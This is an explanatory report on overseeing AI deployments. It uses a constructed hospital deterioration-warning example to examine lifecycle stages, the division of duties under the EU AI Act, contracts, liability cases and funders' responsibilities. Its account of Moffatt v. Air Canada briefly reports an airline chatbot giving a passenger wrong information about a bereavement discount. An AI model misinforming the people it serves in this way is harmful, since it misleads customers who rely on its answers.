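# Overseeing the introduction of an AI system: committees, incident reports, containment and the division of responsibility

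## The parties to an AI deployment and what has to be overseen

Integration is the work of fitting an AI system into an organisation's tasks, data, staff routines and existing software. It lasts from the decision to adopt the system until the organisation retires it. Often one body pays for the system, a company builds it on a model that another company trained, another organisation uses it, and the results affect people outside all of them. Oversight means deciding whether the system should run, watching it while it runs and halting it when it fails. When several bodies share that work, each can easily assume that another is doing it.

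In a constructed example, a regional health authority pays for software that warns ward staff when a patient is getting worse. The vendor designed it to take in pulse, blood pressure, breathing rate, laboratory results and nurses' notes, and to raise an alarm when a risk score passes a threshold. The vendor has no language model of its own, so it rents a general one from a larger AI firm to process the notes. Three hospitals run the software. Hospital A is a big teaching hospital with many very ill patients, Hospital B is a mid-sized general hospital, and Hospital C is small and rural, with one doctor on duty at night. Nurses receive the alarms, and most patients do not know the software exists.

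### From choice to retirement

For each hospital, integration runs through six stages: choice, local testing, a limited trial, full use, updates and retirement.

When choosing the software, the hospital has to decide what it is for. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* (Ngwu, 2026) is about AI tools that interpret heart data, but its requirement also applies here. The local team should specify the target population, the setting, the decision, its timing, the comparison with current practice and the actions that may follow. "When the score passes the threshold, a nurse examines the patient within fifteen minutes" would meet much of this requirement, whereas "Make the wards safer" would be too vague.

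Local testing usually starts with old records. *Evaluation and Monitoring* explains why a hospital should not settle for the producer's own test results, even when they come from similar institutions, because a model that did well on data from academic medical centres may do badly at a hospital with different patients and documentation habits. According to *Appendix A*, the list of roles and tasks that accompanies the AI risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the people who verify and validate a system should ideally not be the ones who tested it.

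After testing the system on old records, the hospital runs a silent trial. *Artificial intelligence in context* (2025), which presents CANAIRI, a collaboration on AI trials, defines a silent trial as connecting the system to the hospital's live operations without letting it affect patient care. The software produces its scores, but nobody on the ward sees them. The hospital can find out whether the data arrive on time, how many alarms a night shift would get and where to set the threshold.

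In the limited trial, the alarms go live, for example on one ward for a few weeks. NIST lists piloting as a deployment task, along with checking compatibility with older software and managing changes in how people work. If the trial goes well, the hospital extends the software to all its wards.

Oversight has to continue after an AI system enters full use, because the system and the conditions it works in keep changing. Ngwu warns that earlier test results may no longer hold after a new software version, an altered data feed, a new device, a shift in the patient population or a redesigned workflow, and calls for reassessment in proportion to the change. After an update, a hospital may therefore have to repeat local testing for at least part of the system.

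ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2022), the international vocabulary standard 22989, sets out a longer sequence for the system itself, with inception, design and verification before deployment, and continuous validation and re-evaluation before retirement. Someone else has usually made most of the design decisions by the time a hospital chooses a system. Retirement is the stage that people plan for least, and an operator may not get to choose its date. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Guidance for AI Applications* (2024), an identical edition of the international standard ISO/IEC 5339, assigns decisions about both a system's inception and its retirement to the management of the company that makes it. If the company in the example drops its product, three hospitals stop using it, whatever they had planned.

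### What testing before use cannot find

Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, name three sources of failure that testing before deployment cannot anticipate: emergent behaviour, attacks and unforeseen uses. Hospitals also face more ordinary causes, because their data, their staff and the software itself all eventually differ from those used in testing.

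Take the data. Even if the software is exactly as accurate at Hospital C as at Hospital A, its alarms will not be worth the same. Suppose it catches 80% of the patients who go on to deteriorate and wrongly flags 10% of those who do not. The share of alarms that are right is then

share right = (0.8 × p) / (0.8 × p + 0.1 × (1 − p)),

where p is the proportion of patients who deteriorate. At Hospital A, let p be 10%. Out of 1,000 patients the software correctly flags 80 and wrongly flags 90, so 47% of alarms are right. At Hospital C, with p at 2%, it correctly flags 16 and wrongly flags 98, and only 14% are right. The numbers are invented but the effect is general. Ngwu describes it for an AI tool that screens electrocardiograms for signs that the heart's left ventricle may be pumping weakly, so that an ultrasound scan can confirm or rule it out: a threshold that suits a referral hospital could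 swamp the ultrasound service when family doctors use the same tool, because fewer of their patients have the condition. And the calculation is generous, since it assumes that the 80% and the 10% survive the move to another hospital. Different monitors, laboratories or ways of writing notes can shift both.

Staff habits are harder to test, and the silent trial cannot measure them because it hides the output from the people who would respond to it. At Hospital C, six in seven alarms are false, so a nurse may reasonably learn to finish the medication round before answering one. On another ward, staff may rely on the software and check less often on patients with low scores. Once people act on the alarms, the records also become harder to interpret, because a patient treated in time does not deteriorate and the successful alarm then looks false in the data. Ngwu therefore wants hospitals to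 evaluate the whole intervention, meaning who receives the output, what that person does next and what happens to the patient.

Changes after deployment also have to be overseen. The hospital makes some of these changes itself, such as when it buys new monitors or merges two wards. The larger AI firm may also replace its general model on its own schedule, changing how nurses' notes are processed at three hospitals that have changed nothing themselves. Some systems change without a new release because they keep training while in operation, which ISO/IEC calls continuous learning. After any of these changes, the old test results no longer describe the system the hospital is running.

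Testing can miss rare failures simply because it covers too few cases. If a fault never appears in 1,000 independent test cases, its true rate could still be about 0.3%, because a fault at that rate would go unseen in 1,000 cases roughly one time in twenty. If the three hospitals together admit 60,000 patients a year, such a fault would occur about 180 times a year.

The early stages are still useful. Simulation, silent testing and a small first trial can expose a missing data feed or an unmanageable number of alarms before many patients depend on the software, which is why Ngwu recommends them. However, Ngwu argues for the sequence in a viewpoint article with one worked example, and does not measure how many failures each stage catches.

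### Who the parties are

The funder pays for the system or its introduction and can attach conditions to the money. The producer builds and supplies the system, and the operator uses it in its own work. The upstream model supplier is the company whose general model is built into the producer's system. The people affected usually have no contract about the system with any of the other parties. A patient at Hospital B did not choose the software, cannot inspect it and may never use it. NIST also notes in its definition that affected individuals and communities do not necessarily interact with the system. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition also counts family, neighbours and work colleagues among those affected.

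Laws and standards use other words for these parties, and sometimes use the same word with a different meaning. The EU AI Act calls the producer a "provider" and the operator a "deployer". It uses "operator" much more broadly. According to *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026), an operator under the Act may be a provider, product manufacturer, deployer, authorised representative, importer or distributor. "Deploy" also varies in meaning. In the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, an AI producer "designs, develops, tests and deploys" products or services, so a company can deploy a product in that sense without using it in its own work.

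| Party | In the example | EU AI Act | ISO/IEC | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funder | Health authority | Outside the list of "operators" | No role of its own | System funder |
| Producer | Software company | Provider | AI producer | Third-party entity, if outside the operator's organisation |
| Upstream model supplier | Larger AI firm | Provider of a general-purpose AI model | AI partner is the nearest fit | Third-party entity |
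| Operator | The three hospitals | Deployer | AI customer | System operator |
| People affected | Patients and their families | Outside the list of "operators" | AI subject | Affected individuals and communities |

The funder has the weakest place in these lists. NIST does name "system funders", but only among the actors of the design phase, alongside data scientists and product managers. Its lists for deployment and for operation and monitoring do not mention them. A funder that also does the buying would come under NIST's separate heading of procurement, which covers people with financial, legal or policy authority over an acquisition. ISO/IEC has clauses on the AI provider, producer, customer, partner and subject and on the relevant authorities, and none on whoever pays. Nor is there a funder in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts whose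 organisers took their definitions of the actors from US and Australian government standards and refined them. That survey does separate the makers of general-purpose models from the makers of specialised systems, which is the line between the upstream model supplier and the producer. (NIST's lists may change: NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) is under revision.)

The omission probably matters little where a firm buys software with its own money, since the payer is then also the customer. It matters more in public services, where the money often comes from a body that will never use the system. *ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act* (2025), from an Irish research centre, lists the dealings between parties that the Act addresses, including those between a producer and an operator, between a producer and a public body through procurement, and between a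 general-model supplier and either the producer or the operator. A health authority that pays for software run by three hospitals does not appear as a party to any of these dealings.

### One body, two roles

The names describe what a body does with a particular system, so one body can hold more than one role. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition expressly allows this. In the simplest case, a hospital becomes both funder and operator when it pays for its own licence after the authority's money runs out.

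If Hospital A's own data team wrote a warning system for its wards, the hospital would be both producer and operator. EU law seems to cover this case, though that is open to some dispute. The AI Act's definition of "putting into service" covers supplying a system for first use to a deployer or "for own use", and the Act does not expressly exclude internal use. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) therefore concludes that a developer running its own system in-house can arguably count as a provider. This reading also bears on AI companies that run their own models internally.

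A funder can also become a producer. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* gives the EU definition of a provider, which also covers a body that has a system developed and puts it into service under its own name or trademark, even free of charge. If the health authority had commissioned the warning software and given it to the hospitals under its own brand, it would fit this definition without having written any of the code. In the example, the company sells the product under its own name, so the authority remains a funder.

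The hospital is the operator, even though nurses use the software every day, because the EU defines a deployer as a person or body that uses a system under its own authority. Nurses are users, and they would also be among the people affected if the alarms were used to measure how quickly they respond.

### Who can see what

In the example, the upstream model supplier can count the requests that reach its model but knows nothing about the patients they concern. The producer can compare alarm rates across the three hospitals but may never learn which alarms were right. Each hospital knows what happened to its own patients but may not know that the other two are having the same trouble. The authority gets whatever its funding terms oblige the others to send. A patient's daughter may notice that nobody came, without knowing that software was involved. Sidhu and colleagues state more generally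 that no single actor can see every possible indicator of harm, so detection has to draw on several actors.

NIST warns that a system's designer or developer may judge its trustworthiness differently from the organisation that deploys it, and that a third-party supplier's tolerance for risk may not match the operator's. For example, a false-alarm rate that looks acceptable in the producer's accuracy figures may be intolerable on a hospital ward at night.

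NIST makes all the actors jointly responsible for determining whether AI is the right technology to use at all. That is reasonable in principle, but a duty shared by everyone gives no one in particular a reason to act. Ngwu is stricter, holding that governance works only when someone has both the information and the authority to act. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports a similar view from a NIST workshop on AI incidents, attended by more than 400 people, where participants stressed that responders need visibility into deployed systems and clear responsibilities across vendors and other partners.

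Overseeing the warning software at the three hospitals means answering three questions. The first is who decides whether the software goes live on a ward and whether it may keep running after an update. The second is whom a nurse tells when the alarms look wrong, and whether the report reaches the producer, the authority and the other two hospitals. The third is who can stop the software at Hospital C at two in the morning, when one doctor is on duty.

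## How responsibility is divided between producers and operators

If the warning software fails and a patient is harmed, the family will ask who is responsible. That can mean who was supposed to prevent the failure, who has to explain it, who caused it or who has to pay. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart separated most of these senses in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968), using the example of a drunken sea captain who had charge of his ship, caused its loss and was liable for it. With an AI system, the four kinds of responsibility often fall on different parties rather than on one person.

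Suppose the larger AI firm replaces its language model on a Tuesday. The new version misreads an abbreviation that nurses at Hospital C use for laboured breathing, so patients with breathing trouble get scores that are too low. The hospital's system owner, the named person who answers for the software from day to day, checks the alarms each week against the patients who deteriorated, but this week she is on leave and nobody covers for her. On Thursday night a patient deteriorates without an alarm and suffers lasting harm.

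The system owner, or whoever should have replaced her, was supposed to catch the fault. The medical director has to explain it to the family, although he has never opened the software. The larger AI firm's new model set off the failure. The software company may have to pay, either because the law makes producers liable for defective products or because it promised the hospital it would.

The AI firm can truthfully say that it had no task at Hospital C, and the medical director can truthfully deny causing the fault. Both statements sound like denials of responsibility, but neither settles who should have noticed the fault or who owes the family money. Before the software goes live, the parties can agree on who does which task, who explains failures and who pays for them, but only an investigation can establish who caused a failure. A contract under which they "share responsibility" does not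 answer any of these questions.

### The problem of many hands

Dennis Thompson, a political theorist, described the "problem of many hands" in a 1980 article on public officials. So many people contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to find anyone who is morally responsible for the result. For an AI system, the argument goes like this:

1. Each party controls only part of the system.
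2. No party's part is enough on its own to produce the harm.
3. A party answers for a harm only if its own part was enough to produce it.
4. So no party answers for the harm.

People who make the argument usually leave out the third step, and it is the weakest.

The claim about control is mostly true, and Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh make a strong case for it in *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (2023). They describe AI products as the joint work of several companies, linked by flows of data and often by rented services. A company can usually see its direct suppliers and customers but not much further along the chain, a limit they call the "accountability horizon". Hospital C, for example, has a contract with the software company but may not know whose language model reads its nurses' notes. Still, it can switch the alarms off and go back to checking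 patients on a schedule. An operator that can switch a system off has a great deal of control over it, provided it finds out in time that something is wrong.

In almost every accident, no single factor is enough to cause the harm. A dropped match starts a fire only if the grass is dry. The harm at Hospital C required a faulty model, a software company that passed it on without catching the fault, and a week in which nobody reviewed the alarms. If people were responsible only for harms that their own part was enough to cause, hardly anyone would ever be responsible for any harm.

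A more useful test is whether the harm would have happened without a given party's contribution. By that test, several parties contributed to the harm at Hospital C. The test is harder to apply when two causes would each have been enough. If the hospital's pagers had also failed that night, no alarm would have reached the nurse anyway, and both the AI firm and the hospital could say that their own failure made no difference. Courts in many countries relax the test in such cases so that the parties do not both escape responsibility.

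The third step therefore does not hold in general. Several parties can be liable for the same loss, and a system owner who skips her weekly review has to explain why, even if no patient is hurt.

The argument is more convincing when everybody has done their job. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a hypothetical hospital with four AI systems from four vendors. System A estimates the risk of an operation, System B advises on anaesthesia, System C warns of deterioration afterwards and System D helps to allocate beds. System C uses tighter alarm thresholds for patients whom System A has rated high-risk. System A's producer then recalibrates it on a larger and more recent group of patients, under a change plan declared in advance. It becomes more accurate for elderly people, but its scores now mean something slightly different. A patient once rated high-risk may no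 longer be, and so may get a looser threshold from System C, which may now perform worse although nobody has changed it.

In this case nobody was assigned to check how the systems work together, so nobody neglected a task. The parties can close this gap before anyone is hurt, but Schnurr leaves open who should do so. The hospital seems the best candidate, since it connected the systems, but it can retest the chain only if System A's producer tells it about the update.

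### When the nearest person takes the blame

Sometimes one person is held responsible for an entire failure. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person's position a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article of the same name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame, protecting the technology and the company behind it. Her cases include the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 2009 loss of Air France Flight 447. In both, public accounts concentrated on the errors of people whose tasks automation had reshaped.

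In 2018, a self-driving test car run by Uber killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone. It also criticised Uber's safety procedures and its supervision of its drivers. Uber settled with members of the family. Prosecutors charged only the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was partly to blame because she had neglected her task, but the company had given her a job that people are known to do badly, watching a machine that rarely needs help.

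Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* that designers of surgical AI assume the surgeon will check the output critically. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated systems, undermines that check, especially when the output is wrong but plausible. A surgeon may also be accused of negligence for following bad advice or for ignoring good advice. The white paper treats surgeons as the final decision-makers, but adds that developers may be liable for defective design or failure to warn, and hospitals for careless implementation or oversight.

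It is reasonable to blame the nearest person if they had the information, the time and the authority to prevent the harm. No alarm sounded for the nurse at Hospital C on Thursday night. If one had, and she had finished the medication round before responding, the case would be harder to judge, since six in seven of the alarms she hears are false. The people who set the alarm threshold had more control over the false alarm rate than she did.

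### Tasks under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act assigns duties to producers and operators of "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes many medical devices and tools for hiring or education. Schnurr treats a ward-level warning system, much like the one in the example, as high-risk. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, the duties begin in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

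The European Commission's *Article 17* requires the producer to run a documented quality management system that covers design, testing, data, risk management, record-keeping and the handling of modifications. The system must also include an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of managers and other staff. A small company can do this on a smaller scale, but must reach the same level of protection.

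The European Commission's *Article 72* requires the producer to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, including, where relevant, how the system interacts with other AI systems. That would give System A's producer a reason to find out what happens to its scores further along the chain. The data may come from operators, so the producer's monitoring partly depends on what hospitals send it. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish a template for the monitoring plan, which leaves the first producers three months to use it.

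The European Commission's *Article 20* requires the producer to correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system immediately if it has reason to think that the system breaks the rules. If the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the producer must also investigate the causes, together with the operator if the operator reported the problem.

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, classed 77.1% of 480 publicly reported AI incidents from 2020 to 2026 as showing no evidence of the monitoring that Article 72 describes. The duty did not yet apply, and they searched public reports for keywords, so they could not distinguish producers that monitored privately from those that did nothing. They also found evidence of at least partial monitoring in 87.5% of the incidents that an organisation detected itself, against 5.3% of the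 rest. This comparison is partly circular, because they used how an incident was detected to help judge whether monitoring existed, and it includes only 24 internally detected incidents.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the operator's tasks. A hospital must use and monitor the system according to its instructions, and assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the nurse who watches the alarms cannot get anyone to act on her doubts, the hospital has arguably failed to give her the required authority. The hospital must also suspend the system if it has reason to think that using it as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and report certain problems to the producer and the authorities.

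The operator must make sure that input data are relevant and sufficiently representative, to the extent that it controls the data. It must also keep automatically generated logs for at least six months, but only the logs it holds. If the warning software runs on the software company's servers, Hospital C may hold no logs.

| Task | Producer | Operator | Upstream model supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
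| Human oversight | Specifies the measures in the instructions | Assigns people with competence and authority | No task under these articles |
| Input data | Manages the data it uses in development | Checks the data it controls | Gives information as agreed with the producer |
| Monitoring | Analyses performance over the system's lifetime | Watches the system in use and informs the producer | Gives information as agreed with the producer |
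| Changes | Manages modifications through its quality system | Keeps to the intended purpose | Gives notice if the agreement requires it |
| Failure | Corrects, withdraws, disables or recalls the system | Suspends use if the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights | Helps as agreed with the producer |

Operators do not always know that they have these tasks. In IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an adviser who helps organisations prepare for the Act reports a common belief that compliance is "the vendor's job". This is one practitioner's experience rather than a survey, but the mistake is easy to make because so many of the Act's duties fall on the producer.

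### When an operator becomes the producer in law

An operator can take on the producer's duties without writing any software. The European Commission's *Article 25* lists three ways this can happen: the operator puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies such a system, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. In the first case, a contract can allocate the duties differently.

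Before a high-risk AI system goes on the market, it must pass a conformity assessment, which checks it against the legal requirements for such systems. A later modification is substantial if the producer did not foresee it in that assessment and it either affects compliance with those requirements or changes the purpose for which the system was assessed. Schnurr gives the example of a retailer that buys a tool to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. Its HR department starts using the tool to assess existing staff for promotion, feeds in performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. If nobody had assessed these uses beforehand, the retailer has probably become the producer in law.

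Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might apply the tool to all its jobs, retrain it on the last twelve months of applications or lower the cut-off for the shortlist through the vendor's own settings page. Lowering the cut-off can change who gets an interview even though it changes no code. Hospital C would make a similar change if it raised the alarm threshold to reduce its nurses' workload. If the software company had assessed a range of thresholds in advance, the hospital should remain an operator as long as the new threshold fell within that range. Schnurr notes that the producer has a strategic choice, because the scope of its first assessment helps determine who must reassess later changes.

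General-purpose AI systems have no such first assessment. A company that builds a CV-filtering tool on a general chatbot becomes the producer of a high-risk system. Schnurr finds it unclear whether the same applies to a company that gives all its staff a chatbot, which some people in HR then begin to use to summarise CVs and compare candidates. He warns that a low threshold could turn many ordinary operators into producers. He also argues that routine updates should generally stay outside the rule on substantial modification. That would benefit companies that update often, and Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the firms that gave support or input to the series in which his paper appeared. As a safeguard, he suggests checking periodically whether many small updates have added up to a substantial one.

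Once an operator legally becomes the producer of a system, the original producer no longer counts as its producer. The original producer must still provide technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. It is exempt from this if it clearly specified that nobody was to turn its system into a high-risk one. An operator can therefore take on the producer's duties without a right to the information it needs to fulfil them. Schnurr finds no direct duty on the operator to tell the original producer that it has modified the system.

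### What contracts have to settle

Article 25 requires a written agreement between the producer of a high-risk system and its suppliers, setting out the information, technical access and other help the producer needs to comply. The amended text explicitly names suppliers of AI models. *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* (Bertuzzi, 2026) had reported in March 2026 that European Parliament officials wanted to extend these duties to general-purpose model providers.

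In practice, the producer may have no one to sign an agreement with. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) explains that companies often rent a model through a cloud provider, so they have no direct contract with the firm that trained it. An AI agent may also call a web service while running, and the service's owner may never learn that the service has become part of a high-risk system.

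Article 25 requires an agreement between the producer and its suppliers, so Hospital C has to negotiate its own protection, and four terms matter most.

**Notice of model changes.** Legal 500's *Managing AI After Approval* (2026) warns that a vendor may substitute a new model after the customer has approved the system, and that existing contracts may not give the customer adequate notice or a meaningful right to assess the change. A useful clause would give Hospital C, for example, thirty days' notice and the right to stay on the old version while it tests the new one. The software company can promise this only if the larger AI firm has promised it the same, because otherwise it will not learn of a new model until the day the model changes.

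The hospital needs access to logs that record each score, the data behind it, the threshold in force and the version of the model that processed the notes. The Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, but the EU's new product liability rules give an injured person three years to sue, counted from when they knew or should have known about the damage, the defect and who was liable. A hospital that keeps its logs for only six months could lose the evidence before a claim arrives.

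According to Legal 500, an investigation involving another company's model may depend on contractual rights to technical records and on that company's cooperation. The contract should name a contact person, set a deadline and oblige the producer to pursue the question with its own suppliers. In the example, the software company can show that the scores fell on Tuesday, but it probably needs the larger AI firm to explain why.

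**Indemnities.** An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses. Suppose the harm at Hospital C costs €1.5 million and the software company has agreed to pay only up to one year's fees, which are €200,000. The hospital could still have to pay the remaining €1.3 million. The indemnity also depends on the software company having enough money or insurance to pay, and Legal 500 advises checking insurance policies for exclusions that concern AI. Even a generous indemnity covers only payment, so the medical director still has to explain to the family what happened.

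### Who has to pay

In the EU, an injured patient's right to compensation comes mainly from product liability law and national rules on negligence, not from the AI Act. The new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but need not prove that the producer was careless. If technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link once the claimant has shown that it is likely.

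Proving a defect could still be difficult for the patient at Hospital C. The software misses one in five patients who deteriorate even when it works as designed, so a missed alarm does not by itself show a defect, though a misread abbreviation might. The patient's lawyers need the logs to tell an expected miss from one caused by a misread abbreviation.

The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the whole product, and each may owe the patient the full amount. The patient could therefore sue the software company, the larger AI firm or both, and leave them to divide the cost. The law thus avoids the many-hands conclusion. Neither company can use a contract to escape liability to the patient.

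The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not discrimination. It does not make a hospital liable merely for using a defective product, although anyone who substantially modifies a product outside its maker's control can count as its manufacturer. Otherwise, a claim against the hospital depends on national law and usually requires proof of fault. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

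Courts elsewhere have begun to deal with organisations that blame their software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that a discount for bereaved travellers could be claimed after booking. Air Canada refused to pay and argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which handles small claims, rejected this argument and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. It ordered Air Canada to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The ruling does not bind other courts. Air Canada was the only defendant, so the case did not settle what a chatbot's producer might owe an airline.

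The US case *Mobley v. Workday* is about whether the producer can be liable as well. Workday makes software that employers use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley sued the company in 2023, alleging discrimination because of his race, age and disabilities. He had been rejected between 80 and 100 times, according to ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*. Workday denies the claims and says its customers "maintain full control of their hiring process".

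In 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case against Workday proceed on the theory that the company had acted as the employers' agent by carrying out part of their hiring. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) attributes the decision partly to a wish to avoid loopholes in liability. Such a loophole could arise if the employer blamed the software and its producer blamed the employer.

The following year the judge provisionally allowed a collective claim by applicants over forty. According to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025), Workday had objected that the effect of its tools could vary between employers, for example if a tool trained itself on one employer's staff. This resembles the many-hands claim that each party controls only a part. The court found that the applicants had enough in common because one recommendation system had allegedly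 been used to score, sort, rank or screen them all. Akin's *District Court Grants Preliminary Certification of Collective Action for Discrimination Claim* notes that Workday can ask the court to reconsider once the parties have exchanged evidence.

The most recent ruling came on 22 June 2026. CNA's *Workday must face California lawsuit over AI bias in job screening tools* reports that Lin allowed claims under California law even from people outside the state who had applied for jobs elsewhere, because the alleged conduct took place at Workday's Californian headquarters. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* reports that the court also rejected Workday's argument that it could not be liable under California's employment discrimination law if its customers were not. The court reasoned that an employer's agent can be directly liable for its own discriminatory conduct. The judge dismissed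 a claim of discrimination against Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. The case is still at an early stage, and no court has decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

Executives do not agree on who ought to pay either. In 2026 IBM surveyed more than 3,200 senior executives in eight countries in Europe and the Middle East, and IT-Online reported the results. Asked about legal liability when an AI system causes significant harm, 20% wanted the operator and the vendor to share it proportionally, 14% would place it on the vendor, and 19% thought it should depend on a regulatory framework that does not yet adequately exist. IT-Online does not report how the other 47% answered. These are opinions about what the law should be. A third of the executives expected to need formal legal or contractual terms by 2027 on vendor liability for failures by AI agents acting without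 human approval at each step. IBM sells both AI systems and tools for governing them, so it has a direct stake in who is liable and benefits if executives feel that their governance is inadequate.

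## What funders are responsible for

Nobody reviewed the alarms at Hospital C that week because the system owner was on leave and had no substitute. Suppose the health authority had bought the software but refused the hospital's earlier request to fund a second person. That refusal would have helped leave the fault unnoticed, even though the authority wrote no code and treated no patients.

It is more useful to judge funders by the decisions only they make than by whether the harm would have happened without them. The three hospitals would have had no software without the authority's money, so the latter test would make the authority a contributor to every failure, including those it could not have foreseen. The decisions only a funder makes are what it pays for, what it leaves out, which terms it sets and what it does when it learns of a problem. The authority should be able to tell the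 family why it refused the second post, but nobody should expect it to explain why a language model misread an abbreviation.

### Four kinds of funder

How much a funder can answer for depends on how much it can see and change.

A public grant-giver, such as a research council, has most influence before it awards the money. The British Home Office funded a £10 million police data programme that included a system for predicting serious violence. *Ethical funding for trustworthy AI* (Gardner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) reports that West Midlands Police, rather than the Home Office, suspended the system in 2020 on the advice of the force's ethics committee.

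A parent company owns most or all of the producer or operator. It can replace the managers, read internal documents and set the budget, so it has less excuse for not knowing about a failure. It also profits if the system succeeds, which gives it a reason to ignore failures.

An investor with a small share knows and controls much less. A fund that owns 5% of the software company may see its accounts every quarter but is unlikely to see an alarm log. Shareholders generally aren't liable for a company's debts beyond what they invested. Still, an investor can ask before investing whether the company has budgeted for monitoring, and one with a seat on the board can continue to ask afterwards.

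The health authority pays for a system that other organisations use. An authority buying for three hospitals has more bargaining power than a small rural hospital when asking the vendor for notice of model changes. If the authority signs a contract that doesn't require this notice, the hospitals have to use the system without that guarantee.

### What a funder can do with its money

A funder first decides whether to pay for an AI system at all. Gardner and colleagues propose that funders require applicants to justify why AI is the right approach to their problem. For the health authority, the alternative might be hiring another nurse for the night shift.

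The authority can then set conditions that each hospital must meet before it receives any money, such as naming a system owner and a deputy, planning a silent trial and describing how the wards will work when the software is off. Gardner and colleagues propose a similar requirement for research grants, though they did not test it. Their "Trustworthy AI Statement" would cover data quality, bias, explainability and governance, and grant managers would check it again after the award. They cite as a precedent two British research funds, worth £1.5 billion and £735 million, that required a statement on gender equality and could reject an application if the statement was inadequate.

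The authority can also pay in stages, for example by funding the silent trial first and the wider rollout only if the local results are good enough. Those results are hard to judge at a small hospital, where few patients deteriorate. In the earlier example, 2% of patients at Hospital C deteriorate and the software catches 80% of them. A trial with 1,000 patients would include only about 20 who deteriorate. If the authority required the software to catch at least 14 of the 20, software that really catches 80% would fail about 9% of the time by chance, and software that catches only 60% would pass about a quarter of the time. The authority would do better to combine results from similar hospitals or run a longer trial. It should also pay for the trial whatever the result, so that the hospital does not lose money by finding a problem.

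Money for monitoring and the fallback is easy to cut because it buys nothing visible on an ordinary day. A hospital that cannot afford the fallback will hesitate to switch the software off. If Hospital C needed one extra nurse each night at €400 a shift, two weeks without the software would cost €5,600. The authority could set that sum aside and bar the hospital from spending it on anything else.

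A right to incident reports would let the authority warn Hospitals A and B about the fault at Hospital C. But someone at the authority would have to read the reports. The right also carries a risk for the authority as funder, because it could not plead ignorance if it received a warning and did nothing.

Finally, it can stop paying.

### Delegating the work and keeping the duty

Drug trials have long had a sponsor that gets others to do much of the work and remains answerable for it. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), the European edition of an international standard for trials of medicines, defines the sponsor as the company, institution or person that takes responsibility for starting a trial, managing it and arranging its financing.

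A sponsor may transfer any of its tasks to a contractor, but it keeps ultimate responsibility for them, including protecting the participants. Contractors should tell the sponsor about any incident that might affect safety or the results. The sponsor should also oversee important work that a contractor subcontracts. If the health authority had the same duty, it could not leave oversight of the larger AI firm entirely to the software company.

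Under the guideline, the sponsor keeps any task that it has not specifically transferred in writing. If a trial has several sponsors, all of them are responsible for anything that their agreement does not assign to one of them. Every sponsor therefore has a reason to insist on a clear agreement before the trial starts.

The sponsor should provide enough resources for the trial and, where relevant, set acceptable ranges for important measures in advance. If a result falls outside its range, the sponsor has to find out whether there is a systemic problem and decide whether to act, but the trial does not automatically stop. The sponsor may also set up an independent committee to recommend that the trial continue, change or stop. The people who monitor the trial at a hospital should not be involved in running it there.

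The doctor who leads the trial at a hospital, called the investigator, remains responsible for the investigator's tasks even when the sponsor has found a contractor to help with them.

The guideline shows that a party can delegate work without losing its duties, but it does not show that paying alone creates those duties. A charity that gives a university money for a trial is usually not its sponsor, because the sponsor is the party that accepts responsibility for managing the trial. The comparison is also limited because many sponsors are drug companies testing their own products, which makes them producers as well as funders. Sponsors answer to regulators and ethics committees, while a health authority that pays for warning software may answer to nobody outside government for how it oversees the project.

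### Review before the money arrives

Stanford University has tried withholding research money until applicants complete a review of their project's risks to society. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes the first year of this Ethics and Society Review. The university's AI institute chose projects on merit and sent them to a panel from fields such as medicine, philosophy, sociology and computer science. Each applicant had to describe the risks, state principles for reducing them and explain how the project's design followed those principles. At least two panellists read each proposal. The panel could recommend against funding, but the institute made the final decision.

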